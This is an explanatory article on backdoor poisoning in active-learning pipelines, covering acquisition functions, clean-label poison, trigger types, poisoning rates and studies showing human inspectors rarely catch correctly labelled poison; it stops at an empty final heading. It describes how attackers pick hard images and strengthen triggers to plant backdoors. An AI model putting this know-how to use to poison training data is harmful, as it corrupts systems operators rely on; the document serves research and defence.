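# Detecting backdoors in active learning, and why checking labels by hand does not stop them

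## Active learning, backdoors and correctly labelled poison

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds. In each round, the model selects samples from a large unlabelled pool for people to label, then trains again with the new labels added. The method exists because labels cost more than raw data. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the example of speech recognition, where labelling a recording word by word can take ten times the recording's length, and labelling individual speech sounds can take four hundred times its length.

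The unlabelled samples often come from outside the organisation that trains the model, from sources such as users' uploads, web pages and photographs taken in the street. An outsider who adds samples can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the trained model assign a class the outsider has chosen to any input containing a certain pattern. The planted samples can have correct labels, so annotators who check labels find nothing to correct.

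### One round of the loop

For example, the operator of a road sign classifier with three classes (stop, speed limit and yield) has a small set of labelled photographs and a pool of many thousands of unlabelled ones. Each round of active learning works as follows.

1. Score. The current model predicts class probabilities for every photograph in the pool, and a rule called the acquisition function turns each prediction into a number.
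2. Select. The photographs with the best scores leave the pool, up to the number of labels the operator will pay for in that round.
3. Label. Annotators assign a class to each selected photograph.
4. Retrain. The operator adds the new photographs and their labels to the labelled set and trains the model on the larger set.

The next round uses the retrained model, which will score the remaining photographs differently. The loop ends when the labelling budget runs out or accuracy is good enough. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated loops on image classifiers, selecting 1 per cent of the pool each round, up to a total of 10 per cent. Photographs stay in the labelled set once added, so a poisoned one added in the first round can influence every later round of training.

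Choosing which points to label can greatly improve accuracy for the same number of labels. In a toy problem from Settles, with 400 points from two classes, a simple classifier reached an accuracy of 0.7 with 30 randomly chosen labels and 0.9 with 30 labels on the points where its predictions were least certain. The gap was narrower on a text task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where accuracy after 30 labels was 0.73 with random choice and 0.81 with active learning.

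The description so far applies to pool-based active learning, in which the system ranks a whole collection before it asks for any labels. In the stream-based form, samples arrive one at a time, and the system decides whether to request a label for each or discard it, for instance by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. A planted sample in a stream only has to pass the threshold, while one in a pool has to outrank other samples to be among the limited number chosen for labelling. Settles notes that researchers usually assume a closed pool, to which nobody adds samples once the loop has begun. This assumption doesn't hold for systems that keep collecting data after deployment, which are also the easiest for an outsider to reach.

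### Three scores for uncertainty

The most widely used acquisition functions measure how uncertain the model's prediction is for a sample. For K classes, p₁ is the largest predicted probability, p₂ is the second largest, and so on down to the smallest.

- Entropy is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all K classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. The samples with the highest entropy go to annotators.
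- Margin is M = p₁ − p₂, the gap between the two leading classes. The samples with the smallest margin go to annotators.
- Least confidence is L = 1 − p₁, the probability that the model's best guess leaves over. The samples with the highest value go to annotators.

Here are the three scores for three photographs of road signs:

| Photograph | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
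|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.081 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.742 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The entropy for photograph A is −0.90 ln 0.90 − 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.394. The entropy for B is close to the three-class maximum of ln 3, about 1.099. If the operator can pay to label only one of the two, B goes to the annotators under all three rules and A stays in the pool.

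The three rules can rank photographs differently. For photograph C, the model gives almost no probability to yield and cannot separate the other two classes, so the margin rule ranks C ahead of B, while entropy and least confidence rank B first. With only two classes, the three rules always give the same ranking.

Other acquisition functions use criteria other than uncertainty. Some pick samples that differ from one another, to cover the whole range of the data. Others train a committee of models and pick the samples on which the models' predictions differ. Experimenters usually include random selection as a baseline.

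An uncertainty score depends only on the model's prediction, so it cannot distinguish a photograph that is hard to classify because of fog from one that somebody made hard on purpose. Settles reported the complaint that uncertainty-based selection tends to pick outliers. Ten years later, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) warned that choosing the sample nearest the decision boundary "plays right into the adversary's hands", because poisoned samples will often be among those selected.

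### Backdoors and the two kinds of poison

Suppose an attacker wants the road-sign classifier to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they carry a small yellow sticker. The sticker is the trigger, and speed limit is the target class. The classifier has a backdoor if it puts signs with the sticker in the speed-limit class and handles all other signs normally. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists other kinds of trigger, including faint patterns blended into the whole image, slight geometric warps, and natural accessories such as a pair of glasses.

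The attacker can get the sticker into the training data in two ways. A dirty-label poison is a photograph of a stop sign with the sticker on it, labelled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. A clean-label poison is a photograph of a real speed-limit sign with the sticker on it, correctly labelled "speed limit". Either way, training can link the sticker to the speed-limit class, and the attacker later puts the same sticker on a stop sign.

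The results of human verification depend on what people look for. If they check only whether the class is right, clean-label poison passes because its labels are correct. In describing the threat, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGE* that when the attacker leaves labels alone, there is no obvious inconsistency for a person to catch. Checking for tampering means looking for alterations to the image. People may well notice a yellow sticker and overlook a faint pattern, but an annotator asked only for the class has no reason to report either.

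NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats limited control over labels as a separate category in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It reports that clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned samples are correctly labelled, typically need more poisoned samples to work than other backdoors. The attacker can also use only samples that really belong to the target class. NIST still considers clean-label backdoors the more realistic threat, because in many systems someone other than the data's supplier assigns the labels. In malware classification, its example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the file is then labelled using anti-virus signatures or other outside methods.

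Backdoors differ from two related attacks. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which the operator can usually see in ordinary performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a few particular inputs, which the attacker leaves unmodified when the model is in use. A backdoor affects every input that carries the trigger, so the attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the inputs to the finished model.

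### How researchers measure an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the probability that f(T(x)) = t, where f is the trained model, T(x) is the test image x with the trigger added, and t is the target class. A rate of 80 per cent means that the model classifies 80 of every 100 stickered test signs as speed-limit signs. If the test images include real speed-limit signs, even a perfect classifier with no backdoor will score about 33 per cent with three equally common classes, or about 10 per cent with ten. Low rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters say whether they left the target class out of the test images.

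Researchers also report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A successful backdoor barely changes this figure, so an operator who tests the classifier on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong.

The poisoning rate is the share of samples that the attacker has manipulated, either in the whole dataset or in the target class. Clean-label poison sits entirely inside the target class, so the share of that class is often more informative. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that in CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 equally sized classes, poisoning every image of one class amounts to only 1 per cent of the dataset. With ten equal classes, the same 1 per cent is a tenth of the target class.

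Active learning adds another quantity, the selection rate, which is the share of the pool's poisoned samples that the acquisition function picks. Suppose a pool has 10,000 photographs, 50 of which carry the sticker, and the budget covers 1,000 labels. Random selection would pick about 5 of the 50, so about 0.5 per cent of the newly labelled data would be poisoned, the same proportion as in the pool. An acquisition function that picked 40 of them would raise the proportion to 4 per cent, eight times that in the pool, without the attacker adding any more poison.

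### What the attacker can do, and what each side knows

The attacker here is an outsider who supplies data. They can add samples to the pool or alter samples on their way into it, and can later give the finished model inputs that carry the trigger. They cannot change labels, interfere with the annotators, edit the training code or alter the model's parameters. Zhi and colleagues set the same limits. They assume the attack targets a deployed model that is adapting to new data, because tampering with the original training set would usually take an insider. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, also assume a malicious data contributor with no control over the model or its training, but some of the attacks they test change labels, which the attacker cannot do when independent annotators assign them.

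Earlier work on active learning assumed conditions more favourable to the attacker. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) criticised an attack that depended on annotators mislabelling the crafted samples, and described a more realistic one that reduced accuracy even when the labels were correct. Both attacks aimed to degrade the classifier and used no trigger.

An attacker could plausibly gain access to the training data. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of images, by buying expired internet domains that the dataset still linked to. NIST considers poisoning hard to mount in practice but lists three documented cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter at about the same time, and the submission of altered ransomware samples to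 the malware service VirusTotal. All three attacks relied on the system updating itself with newly received data. NIST reports no hidden trigger in any of them, so they show that attackers can poison training data but are not evidence of backdoors.

How much the attacker knows about the model matters for selection, because a planted sample has to score well under a model that belongs to somebody else. Three levels are enough for most purposes:

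- Everything. The attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate the score of any candidate before submitting it. Zhi and colleagues assume this level.
- Its confidences. The attacker can send inputs to the model and see the class probabilities that come back. Entropy, margin and least confidence depend on nothing else, so an attacker who also knows which rule is in use can calculate the scores without the parameters.
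- Only its answers. The attacker sees the predicted class and has at best indirect hints about how unsure the model was.

These levels are usually called white-box, grey-box and black-box, but authors define them differently. NIST defines them by what the attacker knows. Abad and colleagues also consider what the attacker can control, and their black-box attacker may only put stickers on real stop signs and hope that somebody photographs them for a training set.

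The defender has the data and runs the training but does not know whether an attack has taken place, let alone the trigger, the target class or the number of poisoned samples. Many defences also assume that the defender has a verified set, a small number of samples that the defender believes have been confirmed as clean or poisoned. Yang and colleagues give their detector, and the rival detectors that need clean samples, 30 clean images per class. Han and colleagues' verified set also contains a few samples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned.

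### Where a defence can act

Research on backdoors usually groups defences by when they are used. Abad and colleagues distinguish defences before, during and after training. *TimeGuard* (2026), on forecasting models, and *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) add a fourth stage, when the finished model receives an input. In active learning, the period before training has several steps, and the defender has different material to work with at each.

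| Point | What the defender has | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | The pool, without labels, and the current model | Screen incoming samples, restrict who may contribute, change the acquisition function |
| At labelling | A person looking at one selected sample | A label check, a tampering check, or both |
| On the labelled data | Samples with their labels, and sometimes a verified set | Flag suspicious samples and remove them |
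| During training | The training procedure | Reduce the influence of samples that may be poisoned |
| On the finished model | The model, and the inputs it receives in use | Search for a trigger, repair the model, filter or clean inputs |

A detector built for the third point cannot be used at the first without changes. Yang and colleagues' detector compares each image with clean images of the same class, but before selection the images have no labels. It also takes its measurements from a model trained on the suspect data, so the defender has to train a model, inspect the data, remove the suspicious images and train again. In an active learning loop, the defender would have to decide whether to do this in every round or only at the end.

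Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60 per cent work on the finished model and 33 per cent work during training, while few act before training. The great majority of the papers tested their defence only against dirty-label attacks. A high detection rate in such a paper is weak evidence that the defence would catch correctly labelled poison, which lacks the mismatch between image and label found in dirty-label samples.

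## Attack experiments: how a correctly labelled sample can plant a backdoor

If an attacker puts a yellow sticker on a speed-limit sign as a trigger, the label "speed limit" is still correct. But a classifier can recognise the sign from its number and shape, so it doesn't need to learn to use the sticker. This was the main obstacle to clean-label backdoors. Researchers overcame it by putting the trigger on images that are hard to classify, which uncertainty-based active learning also tends to select.

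### Making the image harder to classify

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Their trigger was a black-and-white pattern in one corner. When they added it to randomly chosen images and changed the labels to the target class, they could plant a backdoor with about 75 of the 50,000 images. When they added it only to correctly labelled images from the target class, the attack barely worked. Even with the pattern on 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes.

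For their own attack, they first altered the target-class images so that a model would struggle to classify them but a person would still give them the same label. One method used a generative model to blend each image part of the way towards another class. The other method, which worked better, added adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier. With 75 perturbed images, 1.5 per cent of the class, the attack's success rate passed 50 per cent for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not visibly change.

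Turner and colleagues tracked the training loss, a measure of error, on 300 poisoned images to see what the model had learned. The loss on images with the trigger was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but it stayed high throughout training on the same images without the trigger. The model was classifying them by the corner pattern and had not learned to recognise what they showed.

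Adding a little random noise to the images strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. According to the researchers, a very noisy image has few features left, so the model learns to use the trigger only when it has nothing else to go on. But in a real attack, the trigger has to override the features of a clearly visible stop sign. Poisoning every image in the class also backfired, because the model then failed on ordinary images of that class, which an operator would notice.

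### A worked illustration

A logistic model with one weight for the sticker illustrates why hard images matter, though it is much simpler than a real image classifier.

Suppose the model separates speed-limit signs, the target class, from all other signs. It calculates a score z = w·x + v·s, where x is the ordinary features of the photograph, w is their weights, and s is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if not. The sticker's weight, v, starts at zero. The predicted probability that the photograph shows a speed-limit sign is p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

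For a real speed-limit sign, the loss is L = −ln p. Its gradient on the sticker's weight is

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂v) = −(1 − p) × s.

Each stickered speed-limit sign therefore increases v by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a sign that the model already classifies correctly with p = 0.99 and 0.60 for one at p = 0.40, so the second sign increases v sixty times as much. Photographs without the sticker have s = 0 and do not change v, so training on clean data never corrects the mistake.

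The same formula explains why dirty-label poison needs so few samples. If a stop sign is wrongly labelled "speed limit", p may be about 0.01, so the sample pushes by 0.99.

The sticker's weight, v, must also grow large enough to change a prediction. If the model gives a stop sign a 0.01 probability of being a speed-limit sign, its score is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, so the sticker changes the answer only once v exceeds 4.6. An attacker can lower this threshold by using a stronger trigger on the finished model than in the training data. If the trigger is twice as strong (s = 2), a weight of 2.3 is enough. Turner and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained with a faint pattern and tested with the fully visible one. Wherever the faint pattern had succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, the visible one succeeded almost every time.

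In active learning, a photograph with a high uncertainty score also has a large push. The probability of the correct class, p, cannot be higher than p₁, the model's highest class probability, so the push, 1 − p, is at least as large as the least-confidence score, 1 − p₁. An operator who selects the photographs with the highest scores will therefore select photographs that teach the model the trigger well. An attacker could put stickers on speed-limit signs at random, and the acquisition function would select the hard ones.

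The uncertainty score does not always match the push. If the model is confidently wrong about a stickered sign, the push is close to 1 but the uncertainty score is low, so the sign will probably stay in the pool. Attackers can also tune samples to look uncertain, as Zhi and colleagues did.

### Where deep networks may differ

A deep network has no separate weight for the trigger. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, show that each sample's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by terms that depend on the network and the sample. In their experiments, the size of the error became a good substitute for the size of the gradient after a few passes through the data. Scores averaged over several networks identified influential samples better than scores from one. An acquisition function normally relies on only the current model, so its scores may be a noisy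 guide to how well a sample teaches the trigger.

Theory broadly supports this argument. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a network that learns one feature quickly gets little gradient from the samples containing it, and may never learn other useful features. The proof covers a simplified network with two classes and two features, but the effect also appeared in experiments with ordinary image classifiers. With a clean-label poison, the network would learn the shape of the sign quickly and miss the sticker, unless the shape is hard to recognise.

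One experiment suggests that an image's training history is a better guide than a single gradient for choosing which images to poison. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 with a patch and compared ways of choosing the images. The attack success rate was 37 per cent with random images, 53 per cent with the images that had the largest gradients, and 72 per cent with the images that the model had most often "forgotten", meaning that it had classified them correctly and then wrongly later in training. With a much fainter trigger, a slight reduction in the number of shades of blue, the rate rose from 1 per cent with random images to 74 per cent with the most forgotten ones.

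### The main kinds of trigger

Most of the triggers in these experiments belong to one of four families:

- A patch is a small pattern that covers part of the image, such as the one in Turner and colleagues' experiments.
- A stripe signal is a series of faint light and dark bands across the whole image, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, tried on traffic signs.
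- Optimised noise is a faint pattern that the attacker calculates so that a model will associate it with the target class, as Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) did in *Narcissus*.
- Warping bends the image slightly, and according to *WaNet* (2021), people are bad at noticing it while networks detect it easily.

The original warping attack changed the labels of its poisoned images, so its success is weak evidence of how well warping would work when independent annotators assign the labels.

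### Hard images chosen with little information

Turner and colleagues' main attack assumed an attacker with access to data from all the classes, and Wu and colleagues' method also needs a model trained on such data. An outsider who contributes photographs may have images of only one class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with an attacker who supplied the target class's data and knew nothing about the other classes or the victim's model. To find hard images, the attacker used either a public network trained on other pictures or a model they had trained on the target class and unrelated images.

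The choice of images to poison made a large difference on CIFAR-10. With a patch on 5 per cent of the target class, the attack success rate was 31 per cent for randomly chosen images and 90 per cent for the hardest ones, as ranked by a network trained on labelled pictures. With the stripe signal, the rates were 50 and 82 per cent. With optimised noise on only 25 images, they were 13 per cent for easy images, 56 per cent for random ones and 90 per cent for hard ones. The easy images resemble those that an uncertainty-based acquisition function would leave in the pool.

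The results were much weaker on a benchmark of German traffic signs. With 10 per cent of the target class poisoned, the best selection method raised the patch's success rate from 6 to 11 per cent, and the stripe signal's from 48 to 57 per cent. On a second network, one of the four selection methods did worse than random choice for the stripe signal at every poisoning rate. Choosing hard images to poison clearly helps the attack on CIFAR-10, but an attacker with so little information may be unable to identify them in some datasets.

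### How much poison is enough

Early clean-label attacks needed to poison a large share of the target class. In Barni and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, poisoning 20 per cent of the class succeeded 23 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the digit, and the attack weakened quickly below that level. Their traffic-sign attack also poisoned 20 per cent of the class, and in many cases it worked only when the stripes were stronger at test time than in training. Zeng and colleagues found that an ordinary trigger on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images did not work unless about 70 per cent of the class carried it. Their optimised noise needed only 0.5 per cent of the class, or 0.05 per cent of the whole training set.

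The amount of poison needed has since fallen further. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a faint fixed pattern that changed each pixel by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels. The attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time with 20 poisoned images, chosen at random from one CIFAR-10 class, and 74 per cent of the time with only one. A detector that removed 19 of the 20 images could therefore leave enough poison for the attack to work most of the time.

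That experiment used the full labelled dataset for training, whereas active learning labels only part of the pool. If the operator chose 10 per cent of the pool at random for labelling, the selection would include 2 of the 20 poisoned images on average, and none of them about one time in eight. The attack's success would then depend partly on which images the acquisition function selected.

The poisoning rates in different papers are hard to compare:

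| Experiment | Trigger and data | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues | Brightness ramp, handwritten digits | 20% | 23–77%, depending on the digit |
| Turner and colleagues | Patch on perturbed images, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | Above 50% for half the classes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Patch on hard images, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 90% |
| Yang and colleagues, *Checkerboard* | Faint fixed pattern, CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 96% |
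| Yang and colleagues, *Checkerboard* | Faint fixed pattern, 100 ImageNet classes | 40% | 84% |

The last two rows come from the same attack. On the larger and more varied ImageNet pictures, it needed 520 of the target class's 1,300 images, and with 460 the success rate was only 59 per cent. The success rate also depended on the type of network. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it was 99 per cent on one convolutional network but 36 per cent on a vision transformer.

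Older attacks can also succeed much less often when other researchers repeat them. In *Checkerboard*'s comparison on CIFAR-10, each attack used 20 poisoned images and had the same limit on pixel changes. Turner and colleagues' attack, the stripe signal and *Narcissus* all succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that with 10 per cent of the target class poisoned, the stripe signal succeeded 48 per cent of the time and Turner and colleagues' attack 1.8 per cent.

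Differences in training may account for some of this. Turner and colleagues had found that a trigger in one corner became almost useless when the model trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, a common practice. When the pattern was in all four corners, cropping and flipping made the attack more effective. A defence may therefore appear to stop a clean-label attack that hardly worked in the first place. Readers can't rule this out unless the experimenters also report the attack's success rate without the defence.

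Clean-label attacks are difficult on text as well as images. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the same reason for text, which is that the words of a poisoned sample already fit its label.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor with high probability, even if the attacker has not seen the individual training samples. The proof covers linear models and a common type of neural network under stated conditions. However, the attacker in the proof sets the sample's label, and the sample is an artificial point that need not look like a real member of any class. The paper does not study whether a defender could detect such a sample, so the proof does not show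 that it would get past an annotator.

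## Human inspection experiments: what people catch and what they miss

Checking the data by hand can mean any of three tasks. For a photograph of a road sign, they are:

- Assigning a class. The annotator sees only the photograph and decides whether it shows a stop, speed-limit or yield sign. This is the labelling step of an active learning loop.
- Confirming a class. The annotator sees the photograph with a proposed label and decides whether the label is right. This is a label check.
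- Judging whether somebody has altered the photograph. This is a tampering check, and the class of the sign does not matter.

Even the most careful annotators cannot find clean-label poison by doing the first two tasks. They can in principle find it by checking for tampering, and several experiments have measured how often people do.

### Why a correct label gives no clue to the trigger

The argument has three steps.

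1. A speed-limit sign is still a speed-limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it.
2. Annotators who only have to name the class therefore give the same answer with and without the sticker, and they make mistakes equally often.
3. Someone who sees only their answers cannot tell which signs had the sticker.

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 speed-limit signs, 50 of them with the sticker, and annotators name the right class 95 per cent of the time. On average, they give the label "speed limit" to 47.5 of the stickered signs and 902.5 of the others. Stickered signs make up 5 per cent of the signs with that label and 5 per cent of the signs with any other label, the same share as in the original batch, so sorting the signs by label does not concentrate the poison.

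The same argument can be written in terms of odds. Once the operator knows the label ℓ that an annotator gave to one of these signs,

odds(tampered | ℓ) = odds(tampered) × P(ℓ | tampered) / P(ℓ | clean).

The two probabilities on the right are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Even a defender who knew the target class and ignored photographs with other labels would still find clean and poisoned speed-limit signs under the same label.

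Extra annotators do not help against the backdoor. If three people label each sign independently and the operator takes the majority answer, accuracy rises from 95 to 99.3 per cent. It rises equally for signs with and without the sticker, so the poison is still 5 per cent of the signs labelled "speed limit". The extra accuracy slightly helps the attacker. In the logistic model described earlier, a stickered speed-limit sign mislabelled "stop" reduces the sticker's weight, and correcting the label makes the sign work as poison again.

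Software that searches for labelling errors has the same weakness. One common method trains a model and lists the samples whose labels receive a low probability from it. A poisoned photograph that is hard to classify may well appear on the list, but a reviewer will find that its label is correct. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which looks for the samples whose removal most improves accuracy on clean validation data. A backdoor barely affects this accuracy, so removing the poisoned samples would improve it very little.

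The argument assumes that the altered sign still looks to people like the same class. If an attacker distorts a sign so heavily that people also struggle to recognise it, annotators may disagree about it more often, and the operator could treat disagreement as a warning. In active learning this warning would probably be weak, because uncertainty-based selection also sends annotators foggy and half-hidden signs, which people disagree about even when no one has tampered with them.

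Labelling by independent annotators protects against dirty-label poison. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) point out in *MEGATRON* that a trainer who relabels the data may prevent such an attack from working. An annotator labels a stop sign bearing the sticker as "stop", so the model learns that the sticker does not turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign.

### A test with 48 professional inspectors

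Some researchers have treated human supervision as the final defence against poisoned data. To test this view, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 versions of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned each version with a different attack. They manipulated the same 100 images in every version, so differences between the attacks could not come from the choice of images. Three people inspected each version, and nobody inspected more than one.

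The inspectors saw each image with its label and had to say, in a single answer, whether the image was free of tampering and matched the label. One attack changed only the labels, ten changed both the labels and the images, and five changed only the images.

| Poison | Attacks | Inspectors | Share caught | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on an unaltered image | 1 | 3 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
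| Dirty-label poison | 10 | 30 | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Clean-label poison | 5 | 15 | Under 14% | Over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean images as poisoned.

The inspectors caught about as much dirty-label poison as simple labelling errors. The dirty-label images also contained a trigger, which in some cases was a patch or watermark. If the inspectors had often noticed the triggers, they should have caught more of these images than of the ones with only a wrong label. The result suggests that they relied mainly on the mismatch between image and label, although the comparison includes only three people for the label-only attack.

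Inspectors could correctly flag clean-label poison only by finding the image itself suspicious or by luck. An inspector who flagged images at random would flag equal shares of poisoned and clean images. These inspectors flagged up to 14 per cent of the clean-label poison and about 9 per cent of clean images, so at best they did a little better than chance. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the 9 per cent is an average across all three kinds of poison, and the inspectors who saw clean-label poison may have raised more false alarms than the others.

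The five clean-label attacks were a narrow selection. One was Turner and colleagues' attack. Another altered training images so that a network would associate them with a trigger that appears only when the model is in use. The other three were versions of *Narcissus*, Zeng and colleagues' own optimised noise. One version could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, one confined the noise to a fixed shape, and one used only smooth patterns. None of the five used stripes or an obvious sticker, so the average of 86 per cent may not apply to such triggers.

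The images were also only 32 pixels square. At that size, ordinary photographs look blurred and blocky, which may hide a faint alteration. Zeng and colleagues note that they used only one dataset and leave the effect of image resolution to later work.

The inspectors may have worked quickly. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) published a version of the test for other researchers to repeat. It uses *Narcissus* poison and allows 30 minutes for 1,000 images, or 1.8 seconds each. If the inspectors worked at a similar pace, more time might have improved their results. But they caught about nine in ten of the images with wrong labels, so inattention alone cannot explain why they missed so much clean-label poison.

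### How useful a flag is

An operator who removes every flagged image loses clean images as well as poisoned ones. The balance depends on how common the poison is. The following figures apply the measured rates to 1,000 images, using 14 per cent for the share of clean-label poison that inspectors catch:

| Poison in the data | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Flags that are correct | Poison in the remaining images |
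|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 of 100 | 82 of 900 | 15% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.4 of 10 | 90 of 990 | 1.5% | 0.95% |

When 10 per cent of the images are poisoned, about six of every seven flags are false alarms. At 1 per cent, about 64 of every 65 are. In both cases, removing the flagged images reduces the proportion of poison by only about a twentieth.

The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally alert at both poison levels. All 16 datasets in the experiment contained 10 per cent poison, so the results cannot confirm this. People who see one manipulated image in several hundred may pay less attention than people who see one in ten.

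Using several inspectors does not solve the problem either. Suppose three people inspect each image, each with the measured error rates, and their mistakes are independent. If the operator removes an image only when at least two of them flag it, false alarms fall from 9 to about 2 per cent, but the share of poison caught falls from 14 to about 5 per cent. If one flag is enough, the inspectors catch 36 per cent of the poison, but the operator also throws away a quarter of the clean images. A faint trigger is likely to escape all three people for the same reason, so the second and third inspectors would probably help less than these figures suggest.

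The poisoned images that inspectors miss may still be enough for an attack. If inspectors caught the faint pattern of the *Checkerboard* attack at the same 14 per cent rate, about 17 of every 20 poisoned images would remain, and in the experiment described earlier even one was usually enough. Anyone who assembles a verified set by eye faces the same difficulty, and Zeng and colleagues found that a few missed images can ruin defences that depend on such a set.

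Inspection is much more useful when the labels may also be wrong. With 10 per cent dirty-label poison, the same inspectors would flag about 89 of the 100 poisoned images and 82 clean ones. Just over 1 per cent of the remaining images would be poisoned. This advantage disappears when independent annotators assign the labels.

### When people can compare images

When inspectors answer yes or no, each decides how suspicious an image must look before flagging it. Asking them to pick the poisoned image out of a group avoids this problem, because everyone makes the same number of choices and the score expected from guessing is known.

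Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested whether people could pick out poisoned images. They studied training sets that a developer enlarges with images from a generative model. Their attack altered the generator's internal representation of an image instead of its finished pixels. The researchers told twenty participants what triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five images and asked them to pick the poisoned one in each group. They used 200 groups for each of three datasets.

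| Dataset | Participants picked the wrong image | Expected from guessing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small sample | 80.8% | 80% | 98.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, small sample | 80.4% | 80% | 72.4% |
| Cars | 79.5% | 80% | 39.9% |

The participants did no better than chance. Someone who recognised one poisoned image in twenty and guessed the rest would have been wrong only 76 per cent of the time. If each participant judged all 200 groups, there were 4,000 choices per dataset, enough to distinguish that error rate from chance. Two of the datasets contained high-resolution pictures, so small image size cannot be the only reason people miss faint triggers.

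The participants also had advantages that an ordinary annotator lacks. They knew that every group contained a poisoned image, had four clean images to compare it with, and had been told what to look for. However, Xiang and colleagues point out that generated images have flaws, which make triggers harder to identify. People might do better with real photographs.

Gong and colleagues tested whether people could spot their attack, which splits a trigger into parts and fades them into the image. They explained the attack to 50 volunteers, all students or staff aged 20 to 30, and then showed them 80 poisoned images, each beside its clean counterpart. For about half of the poisoned images, fewer than 48 per cent of the answers were correct, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The volunteers identified the other half more often, and some of those images may have had visible flaws. An annotator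 in an active learning loop has no clean copy for comparison, so this test probably overstates what annotators would notice.

A tampering check may still help by forcing attackers to use fainter triggers. When Gong and colleagues faded most of their trigger from full strength to 6 per cent, the attack success rate fell from almost 100 to 82 per cent on traffic signs and from 99 to 94 per cent on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues adjusted older clean-label attacks until they were invisible and tested them on six datasets. On average, *Narcissus* then succeeded 25 per cent of the time and Turner and colleagues' attack 2 per cent, though several of the datasets were small, which may also have weakened these attacks. Xiang and colleagues' own attack averaged 72 per cent, so the newest methods lose much less effectiveness when made invisible.

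People are much better at detecting poisoned examples when the same visible pattern repeats. In a small test on Python code, three experienced software engineers looked for poisoned functions in samples of 375, about 5 per cent of which contained a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed block of code that never runs, they found every copy. One engineer noticed that an exception-handling statement had appeared several times and used the editor's search to find the rest. When the trigger consisted of variable names chosen separately for each function, the engineers found only about 4 per cent of the poisoned functions and took almost three times as long. These attacks also changed the labels, so the test is evidence about how visible the triggers were, not about clean-label attacks as a whole.

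This result suggests that inspecting images together would work better than showing them one at a time. If an operator laid out all the newly labelled speed-limit signs, a yellow sticker on 40 of them would be easy to notice. If ten annotators divided the photographs, each would see about four stickers and might not find them suspicious. None of the image experiments tested such a layout, and it probably would not reveal noise that people cannot see even with a clean copy beside it.

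### Triggers that look like ordinary objects

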